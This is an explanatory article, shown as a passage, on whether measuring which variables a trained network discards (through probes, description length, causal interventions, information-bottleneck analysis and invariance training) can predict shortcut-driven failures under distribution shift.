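# Predicting misgeneralization from the variables a trained network discards

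## What it means for a network to discard a variable, and why that might predict failure

The examples used to train a neural network often fit more than one rule, because two or more properties of the input may predict the right answer equally well. Training then tends to produce a network whose output depends on some of these properties more than on others, and whose internal activity may contain little information about the rest. This makes no difference while the properties occur together, but it can make a large difference when they do not. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has tools for measuring which properties a network still represents, so an engineer could in principle look for missing ones before deployment. It is less clear whether such a check predicts failure.

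An image classifier is trained to sort pictures into discs and squares. In its training set every disc is red and every square is blue, and it makes no mistakes on new pictures from the same source. An engineer then tests it on discs and squares coloured red or blue at random. A network that sorts by shape still gets everything right, but one that sorts by colour gets about half the pictures wrong. If the engineer instead makes every disc blue and every square red, the network that sorts by colour gets them all wrong.

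Shape is the *core variable*, the property that determines the right answer both in training and after the change. Colour is a *shortcut variable*, which predicts the right answer in training but not afterwards. The change is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training inputs and later ones. Pictures from the original source are *in-distribution*, and the recoloured ones are *out-of-distribution*. The network that sorts by colour fails on the recoloured pictures even though it still separates red from blue perfectly. This is *misgeneralization*, competent behaviour in new conditions that follows the wrong rule or goal despite good training performance.

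A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's output numbers are its activations. The activations of a chosen layer, treated as the network's summary of the input, are a *representation*, written h below. The network has kept shape up to that layer if h differs between a red disc and a red square, and has discarded it if h is identical for the two.

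Both networks have 100% held-out accuracy, and the usual argument for looking inside them is that this measure can't tell them apart. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists predicting future failures as one of three things interpretability could add to ordinary testing, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A *marker* is a number that an engineer computes from a network and in-distribution data alone to forecast out-of-distribution performance.

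### Probes and their baselines

The standard tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from a network's representation without changing the network's weights. The researcher runs thousands of pictures through the network, records h for each, pairs it with the picture's shape, then trains the probe on most of the pairs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a probability for each label from weighted sums of the numbers in h.

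A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, and the obvious baseline, chance, can be high. For one set of named-entity labels used in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time, so a probe with 93.5% accuracy improves on that by only 7.5 percentage points.

The untrained network is a stricter baseline because random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe can often unscramble the result. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe on the model's second trained layer chose the correct tag out of 45 for 96.6% of words. On an untrained layer that received the same word vectors, the figure was 96.3%.

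A probe can predict a tag accurately either by reading it from the representation or by learning the tagging itself. Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to tell these apart. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags carry no grammatical information, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorising random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.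 Selectivity also distinguished the two layers that accuracy could not, with 31.4 points for the trained second layer and 20.6 for the untrained one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for removing the ambiguity of real language, since "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. It argues that the best possible solver is therefore a pure memoriser, which is not what the real task calls for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when the probe was moved from a trained model to a random one, so it also depends on the representation. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but selectivity does not cleanly separate the probe's contribution to accuracy from the network's.

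A variable is *decodable* if a stated kind of probe can predict it from h better than a stated baseline. Training has *suppressed* a variable if it is less decodable in the trained network than in the untrained one, even if a probe still beats chance. A variable is *discarded* once it is no longer decodable by the stated kind of probe. A discarded variable is not necessarily absent from h, since absence would mean that no function of h, however complicated, gives any information about it.

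### Description length: how hard the reading is

Accuracy records how well a probe does in the end and leaves out the effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once by treating probing as a problem of communication. Two people hold the same representations, but only the sender knows the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both share a model that gives the correct label probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.07 bit at p = 0.95. The difficulty is that the receiver has no trained model. In the *online code*, both sides get one by training the same probe on the labels already sent:

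1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels with no model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Both sides train a probe on those labels. The sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the data.
3. Both train again on everything sent so far, and the sender encodes up to 0.4%. The process repeats at 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%.
4. The sum of all the bits is the description length.

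Suppose there are 10,000 pictures and two shapes. The first ten labels take one bit each. If a probe trained on those ten pictures can read shape from h well enough to give the right answer probability 0.95, the other 9,990 labels take 0.074 bits each, and the total is about 750 bits. In another layer, the probe might stay at chance until it has 2,500 labels and reach 0.95 after that. The first 2,500 labels then take one bit each, the remaining 7,500 take 555 bits together, and the total is about 3,055 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second description is about four times as long. The two layers differ in *extractability*, the usual word for how little data and effort a probe needs to read a variable.

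On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. But the description length, measured with the online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly on this layer eight times, and description length never did. Description length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly. For parts of speech on the first layer above the word vectors, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the untrained one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

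The measure still depends on the choice of code. Voita and Titov also computed a second code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly, and the two codes mostly agree. They disagree about the second layer in the results for coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). The online code is shorter for the trained network than for the untrained one, 55 kilobits against 65, while the code with explicit weights is slightly longer, 56.8 against 54.3. Training therefore made coreference easier to read by the first measure but slightly suppressed it by the second, so anyone who reports suppression needs to state which code they used.

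### Usable information

Everything so far is relative to a kind of probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made that dependence into a definition. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, say all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average cost, in −log p as before, at which a member of V can predict Y without any input, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest cost with X in hand. The usable information that X holds about Y is the saving:

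I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information I(X; Y), which measures the total statistical dependence between X and Y. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise, it is proportional to the variance explained by ordinary regression.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted encrypted messages. An encrypted message holds as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But it holds almost no usable information for a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although no computation can increase Shannon information. A network's layers do something similar when they turn pixels into features that a linear classifier can separate. A linear probe may fail to find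 shape in an early layer but find it easily in a later one, even though the network received no new input in between.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to what a representation adds to a baseline. They measured how much better a probe predicts a word's part of speech from the word's identity and a layer's representation together than from the identity alone. For the discs and squares, the matching quantity is how much better a probe predicts shape from colour and h together than from colour alone.

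### Two causal tests: erasing and swapping

A successful probe shows only that a variable can be read from the network. To learn whether the output depends on the variable, a researcher has to change its encoding inside the network. The variable is *causally used* if this changes the output in the way the variable's role predicts.

One way is to erase it. Elazar and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the property from h. For a property with two values the classifier's weights form a single direction w, and the next step subtracts from h whatever lies along it:

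h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

A new classifier trained on what remains may find another direction that still predicts the property. The researcher removes that direction too, and repeats the procedure until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. The researcher then runs the cleaned representation through the rest of the network and compares the output with the original output.

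Any damage to h can hurt performance, so the method has two controls. The first removes the same number of directions at random. The targeted erasure must hurt performance more than this to count as evidence that the network uses the property. The second control restores the property by attaching its true label to the representation after erasure and retraining the later layers. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. If not, the erasure also removed other information. Removing many directions makes this likely, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) argues for two more precise erasure methods.

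The other test, called an interchange intervention, replaces the variable's value with a different one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes running a network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and replacing an internal state in the base run with the corresponding state from the source run. If the base is a red disc and the source is a red square, the researcher copies the part of h that encodes shape from the square's run into the disc's run and lets the later layers finish. If the network uses shape, its answer changes from "disc" to "square". The same procedure with a red disc and a blue disc tests for colour. *PLOT* (2026) defines the score as the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction.

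A variable rarely sits in one neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) covers variables spread across many, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general form, which is to translate the activations reversibly into new coordinates, make the swap there, and translate back. The translation must stay simple, because a complex enough one can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever causal model the researcher has in mind, according to a finding reported in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

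### Why a lost variable puts a floor under the error

Discarding a variable might predict failure because the later layers of a network receive only h. If h no longer contains any information about shape, those layers cannot recover it, and the network must make mistakes on pictures where colour no longer predicts shape.

Information theory turns this into a number. Write S for the true shape and Ŝ for the network's answer. Because the answer depends on the picture only through h, the *data processing inequality* applies: I(S; Ŝ) ≤ I(S; h). The answer can hold no more information about the shape than the representation did. *Fano's inequality* then converts missing information into errors. For a variable with two equally likely values, Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give it in this form, with information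 in bits and P for the probability of error:

I(S; Ŝ) ≥ 1 − H₂(P), where H₂(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

H₂(P) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P. It is 0 when P is 0 and rises to 1 bit at P = 0.5.

A balanced shape variable carries one bit. Suppose 0.2 bit of it survives in h. Then H₂(P) must be at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the error rate P must be at least about 0.243. The network will get the shape wrong on at least 24% of the pictures, no matter what the later layers compute or how long they are retrained. The minimum error rate is 11% if half a bit survives and 50% if nothing does.

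The result depends on conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The 0.2 bit must be the information h carries about shape *on the shifted pictures*. On the training pictures, a layer that encodes only colour still carries a full bit about shape, since red means disc. The chosen layer must also be the only route from input to output. If a connection skips it, information about shape can reach the output without being measured at that layer.

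Fano's inequality needs an upper limit on the information in h, but a probe gives a lower limit. A probe that extracts 0.2 bit proves that h contains at least that much, and a better probe might find more. The best probe does set an upper limit on the network's performance if the probe family includes every function the rest of the network could compute. This condition is easiest to meet at a classifier's last hidden layer, because the output that follows is usually a linear classifier. In that case, if the best linear probe on that layer gets shape right on 76% of the shifted pictures, the network's own output cannot do better. A linear probe on an earlier layer gives no such guarantee, because the layers in between may decode information that the probe cannot. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use a property that a probe reads no better than chance, but this conclusion is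 safe only if the rest of the model is no more powerful than the probe.

Even when the lower bound on error holds, the real error may be far above it. A network whose last layer keeps 0.2 bit of information about shape could get as few as 24% of the pictures wrong, or it could classify by colour and get half of them wrong.

### Lost, kept but unused, kept and used

If shape is missing, error follows, but the presence of shape doesn't tell us whether the network will err, because the later layers may give it no weight. For example, if a classifier's training pictures always paired shape with colour, its output layer could rely entirely on colour even though the layer below encodes both. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, makes the general point that information has no role in producing behaviour if one part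 of a system formats it for reading but never passes it on. Barez and colleagues mention that networks may contain such "leftover" information from earlier processing. The possibility is real, since Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe read a linguistic property and how much erasing that property hurt a language model's predictions.

So a core variable can be in one of three states at a given layer.

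| State of the core variable | Probe | Erasing or swapping it | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Fails, even with separating inputs and a strong probe | Nothing to act on | Error at or above the floor; retraining the later layers does not help |
| Kept but unused | Succeeds | Output stays the same | Error can be as high as if the variable were lost; retraining the later layers can repair it |
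| Kept and used | Succeeds | Output changes as predicted | Error is low, unless the output also depends on the shortcut |

A probe can show whether a network has lost or kept a variable, but not whether the network uses a variable it has kept. A causal test on in-distribution inputs can usually show whether the variable is used. However, Barez and colleagues point out that if the network holds a second copy of the variable, or can reach the same answer by another path, erasing one copy leaves behaviour unchanged even though the network uses the variable.

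The last row of the table needs a qualification, because networks can use shape and colour together. When the two agree, both push the output the same way, and a causal test will correctly show that shape affects the output. On a blue disc they push it in opposite directions, and the network's answer depends on which has more weight. To predict the error, an engineer needs to know how strongly shape affects the output relative to colour, not just that it does.

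Losing the core variable is enough to make a network fail under the shift, but a network can also fail while retaining it. Finding the variable missing can therefore justify a confident warning about the shift, but finding it present is weak evidence that the network will generalize unless a causal test backs it up.

### Failed probes and inseparable variables

A failed probe shows that probes of this kind, with this much data, cannot read the variable from this layer. Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low probe accuracy as an inappropriate use of the method. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that researchers have strong evidence of absence when every probe they try has failed, though later work could still overturn it. The two positions are compatible because the strength of the evidence depends on the range of probes tried. Using a larger probe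 doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since a powerful probe can compute the variable from other information in h, and its success is then weak evidence about the network.

The other limit is more fundamental, and more probing does not remove it. In the training set of discs and squares, each shape has its own colour, so a probe trained to predict shape is also a colour probe. Accuracy, description length and usable information are therefore equal for the two variables, whatever the network does. The conditional measure fails as well. Once colour is known, no uncertainty about shape remains on these pictures, so h adds no information about shape beyond colour for any possible network. Erasure has the same problem because it removes the direction that such a probe found.

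Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in a translation system. They imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and a neuron whose activity makes the system choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would make the system biased, or men, which would make it correct, and both descriptions fit the training data perfectly.

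Variables in real data are seldom paired so completely, but a strong correlation is enough to mislead a probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, note that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognising individual words, since most words belong to only one category. They instead predict the representation from several labelled features at once, then drop one feature and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. This separates the contributions of features that are correlated but not identical. If two features are identical, neither appears to contribute, because the prediction is just as good with only one of them. *Representation in large language models* discusses a similar problem in work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who examined probes that seemed to detect from a language model whether a statement was true. The probes did badly on negated statements.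 They had probably misgeneralized, having learned something that was correlated with truth in their training sets.

The remedy is to test the probe on inputs that separate the variables, such as red squares and blue discs. A few exceptions in the training data are enough. If 500 of 10,000 pictures break the pattern, a probe that reads only colour is right on 95% of all the pictures but wrong on every one of the 500, so its score on the exceptions shows that it is reading colour. If there are no exceptions, someone has to find or make them, and must first have thought that colour might vary independently of shape.

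An engineer who has a set of blue discs can show them to the classifier and count the errors, which is a better test than a probe of whether the network fails on blue discs. The probe is useful for distinguishing a variable the network has lost from one it retains but doesn't use, and so for determining whether retraining the last layers can repair the network or whether the loss occurs in earlier layers. A marker in the strict sense can use only in-distribution data, so it cannot work by reading the core variable when the training data never separate that variable from the shortcut. It has to measure something else about the representation and rely on an observed link between that quantity and failure.

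## The information bottleneck dispute: does compressing the input help or harm?

Without any separating inputs, an engineer could still measure the total information a representation keeps about its input. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the *information bottleneck* principle, that a representation should keep as little of this information as possible while still predicting the label. In 2017 Tishby and a co-author claimed that deep networks compress their inputs in this way during training and generalize because of it. Later experiments contradicted much of the claim. Most of the dispute concerned new inputs from the same source as the training data, and compression can have quite different effects when the source changes.

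### The objective, and a case where it removes the core variable

Let X be the input, Y its label and h the representation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, describe the best h as the one that minimises

I(X; h) − β I(h; Y)

Here I(X; h) is the number of bits h carries about the input, I(h; Y) is the number it carries about the label, and β sets the weight of I(h; Y) relative to I(X; h). When β is large, the best h keeps all the information in the input about the label and as little else as possible.

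Suppose someone labels pictures of discs and squares, gets one label in ten wrong, and then colours each picture to match its label. Each label appears on half the pictures. Colour now matches the label every time, and shape 90% of the time. After the shift, the labeller still gets one label in ten wrong but picks colours at random. The table gives the objective for β = 2.

| What h holds | I(X; h) | I(h; Y) | Objective | Error after the shift |
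|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1.00 | 50% |
| Shape alone | 1 bit | 0.53 bit | −0.06 | 10% |
| Both | 1.47 bits | 1 bit | −0.53 | 50% if the output follows colour, 10% after retraining the last layer |

Storing colour in h takes one bit. Shape agrees with colour nine times in ten, so adding shape takes only H₂(0.1) = 0.47 bit more. Shape adds no information about the label, because colour already determines the label. For any β above 1, colour alone has the lowest possible score, because h cannot hold more bits about the label than about the input, and the label contains only one bit.

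Fano's inequality implies that a network that kept only colour can do no better than guess once the colours are random. A network that kept both variables might fail just as badly at first, but an engineer could repair it by retraining its last layer on a few recoloured pictures. The repair is possible because the network kept the 0.47 bit that the objective penalises.

If the two reliabilities are reversed, so that shape always matches the label and colour matches it 90% of the time, the calculation is the same with shape and colour exchanged. The best representation then holds only shape, and a network that uses it makes no errors however the colours change.

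A network that kept both shape and colour would be less safe than one that dropped colour, because an unusually strong colour could change its output. Suppose its output layer adds a shape score (+1 for a disc, −1 for a square) to half of a colour score (+1 for red, −1 for blue), and a positive total means "disc". A blue disc scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network outputs "disc". But if a new camera produces a blue three times as strong as any in training, the disc scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the network outputs "square".

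In both versions, the compressed network keeps one bit about the input and one bit about the label, and it makes no training errors. Only one version fails after the shift, so a marker that uses only these two amounts of information cannot distinguish the two versions.

### The claim that training has two phases

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on a task with 12 binary inputs, which gives 4,096 input patterns, and a yes-or-no label. Each hidden neuron used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded the bin of every neuron in a layer for every input pattern. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

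The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the next thousands of passes. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this later period the compression phase. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Early in training, most batches move the weights in a similar direction. Once the error is small, the differences between batches dominate and the weights move more randomly. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement erases details of the input that the label does not require. They believed this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".

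In their own experiments, when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the layers' information about the label. So even on the original task, compression did not always remove only the irrelevant part of the input.

### What the experiments had measured

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a different method of estimating information.

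A single neuron is enough to explain the difference between tanh and ReLU. A tanh neuron multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh. While w is small, increasing it spreads the activations over more bins, and the measured information rises. When w is very large, almost every activation lies close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are in use and the measured information falls to about one bit. A tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will go through this rise and fall. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading as w grows.

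Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness between batches. The tanh networks compressed as before, so random drift in the weights was not the main cause of the compression.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, raised the more basic problem that the measured fall in I(X; h) must come from the bins. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, almost every setting of the weights also gives different inputs different activations. The activations of any layer therefore identify which of the 4,096 patterns went in, and I(X; h) equals log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X; h) is infinite. The true value cannot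 fall in either case. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves approached the constant value.

The bins do reflect a real effect called *clustering*. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class move closer together until many share a bin. To study this with a quantity that can change, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add a little random noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. The noise makes very close activations hard to tell apart and keeps I(X; h) finite. In these networks, I(X; h) rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered. The 2019 journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* likewise attributes the 2017 findings to the assumptions needed to obtain a finite number.

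If clustering leaves shape visible only in the sixth decimal place of an activation, h still contains information about shape in Shannon's sense, but almost none of it may be usable. An estimate of I(X; h) in a deterministic network depends on how small a difference between activations the researcher decides to count.

Activation functions do not explain every result. Saxe and colleagues saw no compression in the linear networks they studied, whereas Goldfeld and colleagues saw it in a noisy linear network on the 12-input task. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes further disagreement. Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains irrelevant information, and a later analysis found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

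### Networks that generalize without compressing

Saxe and colleagues examined whether networks need compression to generalize, using linear networks that learn to imitate another, fixed linear network. In this setting they could calculate both the error on new inputs and, assuming a fixed amount of noise, the information in the hidden layer. One network generalized well without compressing. Another, trained in conditions chosen to encourage overfitting, followed a similar information curve but generalized badly. They also trained tanh networks on 30% of the patterns, and these compressed strongly but still overfitted.

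Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their noisy networks. A tanh network reached 97% test accuracy, but its test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes through the data, while two of its layers were compressing. They trained a second network with a penalty that kept its weights from pushing neurons to the ends of the tanh range. Compression almost vanished, accuracy was 98%, and the test loss did not rise.

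The clearest counterexample is a network that cannot lose information before its final step. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, split the activations at each stage into two halves, a and b, and compute the next pair as follows:

a′ = b, b′ = a + F(b)

F can be any stack of ordinary layers. Computing b = a′ and then a = b′ − F(b) reverses the step. The actual network also rearranges the activations between stages, which is reversible too. Information can disappear only at the end, where the network averages the activations over the image and converts them into 1,000 class scores.

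On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version of the invertible network had a 24.7% error rate, the same as a conventional 50-layer ResNet, but it needed 181 million parameters compared with the ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters had an error rate of 26.7%. Discarding information in the hidden layers is therefore unnecessary for good classification, even on a large task. Activations still clustered by class more tightly from layer to layer, so clustering does not require discarding information either. Reconstructing the input from the activations was very sensitive to small changes in them, which suggests that some of the preserved detail would be hard for a probe to read.

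Saxe and colleagues did find one kind of compression that resembles the original idea. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 helped predict the answer and 70 were noise. The network's total information about its input showed no compression phase, but its information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell. This fall happened while the network was learning to use the other 30 inputs, not in a separate phase. A network can therefore discard particular variables even when its total information about the input shows no compression phase.

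### Bounds on the generalization gap

The main theoretical reply, *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023), examines whether compression limits the *generalization gap*, the difference between a network's loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new ones from the same source. An earlier conjecture bounded the gap using I(X; h) alone. That bound fails because the layers that produce h also learn from the training examples, and can memorise them even if h contains little information about any single input.

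The corrected bound includes a term for memorisation. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most about

√( (I(X; h | Y) + I(φ; D) + 1) / n )

where n is the number of training examples. I(X; h | Y) is the information h holds about the input beyond what the label already gives. I(φ; D) is the information that φ, the part of the network leading up to h, holds about the particular training set D.

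Kawaguchi and colleagues tested these quantities on 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The smallest value of I(X; h | Y) across layers had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap in loss, and the best estimate of the two terms together reached 0.85. These numbers also depend on noise added for the analysis, but they are good evidence that compression has some connection with ordinary generalization. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling compression as one way to reduce the gap, but not a necessary one.

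The bound does not apply when the data distribution shifts, as the coloured shapes show. When colour always matches the label, a representation of colour alone has I(X; h | Y) = 0, while one that includes shape has 0.47 bit. If the memorisation term is equal for both, the bound is tighter for the colour-only network, which will fail when the colours become random. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples.

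Recent work has not settled the dispute. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the principle in terms of synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. It reports clear compression phases in many settings where the standard measure shows none. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea of lossy compression to the training of language models. However, *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still lists unreliable estimates, dependence on the activation function and unclear causation among the objections. On in-distribution data, then, compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, though networks that keep less surplus information often have a smaller generalization gap.

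### Different pictures, identical outputs

Researchers can also use reversible networks to see what a classifier ignores. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built one that turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to turn this combination into an image. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. They could do this with almost any pair. They found the same weakness in a conventional 152-layer ResNet by searching for images with nearly matching scores.

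They called this *excessive invariance*, meaning that the output stays the same even when the content that determines the right answer changes. To test its effect under a distribution shift, they added a shortcut to MNIST digits. In one dataset, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the picture indicated the digit, and the test pictures lacked the pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the test pictures paired digits and textures at random. With the shortcut in place, all the networks had error rates under 1%, compared with the 90% expected from random guessing.

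| Network | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional ResNet | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network, standard training | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Reversible network, modified training | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The reversible network cannot have lost the shape of the digit, because running it backwards recovers the whole picture. With standard training, it still misread more than half the digits once the pixel was gone. Its full list of numbers kept the shape, which is the core variable, but its answer made too little use of it. On ordinary MNIST, a new classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues trained on the ignored numbers alone was more accurate than the network's own class scores.

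They trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which only requires the class scores to predict the label. If one pixel already predicts the label perfectly, adding the digit's shape doesn't improve the loss. Their modified training adds a second classifier that learns to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. Anything that predicts the label then has to move into the class scores, even if it repeats what the pixel already provides. The bottleneck objective does the opposite, because it penalizes keeping a second predictor once the first is perfect. The modified training reduced the errors considerably, but they remained high.

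Training a network to ignore irrelevant changes can make it ignore more of the relevant ones too. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes to an image were more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to changes that alter the image's true class but not the classifier's output.

### Combining compression with invariance

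If compression can remove either variable, training needs some other way to identify the shortcut. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) uses training data from several sources, called environments, and requires h to have the same relation to the label in all of them. Suppose colour matches the label in 99% of pictures from one source and 95% of those from another, while shape matches it in 90% of pictures from both. The invariance condition rules out colour because colour's relation to the label differs between the sources. It would not rule out colour if colour matched the label perfectly in both.

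Ahuja and colleagues give examples in which invariance and the bottleneck each fail when used alone. In one, which is the reversed version of the coloured shapes, the core variable determines the label exactly and the shortcut agrees with the label most of the time. Invariance allows a classifier to give the shortcut some weight, and the bottleneck removes that weight. In another, the label depends on two core variables together, with some noise, and a single shortcut predicts the label better in training. Encoding the core variables takes two bits and encoding the shortcut takes one, so the bottleneck keeps the shortcut. Invariance excludes the shortcut as long as the shortcut's reliability varies between environments.

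For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the two constraints together are enough in both kinds of case, under certain conditions on the training environments. They also prove that no linear classification method can guarantee success if the core variables separate the classes cleanly in training and can take new values afterwards.

In their experiments, the bottleneck was a penalty on the variance of the representation, a simple substitute for its information content. The table gives accuracy after the shift.

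| Dataset | Standard training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, exact labels | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

With exact labels, the digit's shape predicts the label better than its colour does, and the bottleneck accounts for the whole improvement. With noisy labels, colour is the better predictor in training, and the bottleneck alone raises accuracy only to the level of guessing between two classes. Most of the remaining improvement comes from invariance. Results on photographs are less consistent, and on COCO, combining the bottleneck with invariance did worse than using the bottleneck alone.

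Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both penalties when an engineer does not know which kind of case applies, which they expect to be the usual situation with real data. The method needs several environments because it detects a shortcut by differences in the shortcut's reliability between them. If the training data come from a single environment, or if the shortcut is equally reliable in every environment, neither penalty can show whether the network dropped the core variable or the shortcut.

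## Shape, colour and texture: which predictive variable survives training

A researcher who generates the training pictures knows every variable in them and can generate others that separate those variables. Probes can then show which of them a trained network has kept. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared shape, colour and texture this way in *What shapes feature representations?*. They then built a smaller task to measure both what a network represented and which variable its output followed.

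### Three variables in the same pictures

The researchers rendered ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, with 100 pictures of each combination. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, to classify the pictures by one of the three variables. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes to identify all three variables from the upper layers. Each probe chose among seven values, so chance was 14.3%. The pictures used for the probes combined shapes, colours and textures independently, so a probe could not identify shape from colour.

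Untrained networks were the baseline, and probes could already decode shape, colour and texture from them at better than chance. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the picture for local patterns). Shape was the next most decodable, then texture, and the order was the same in ResNet-50.

In the first experiment the three variables were independent, so only one of them predicted the label. Training made that variable more decodable, unless it was already perfectly decodable, and made the other two less decodable. Both could still be decoded above chance, so training suppressed the irrelevant variables without discarding them.

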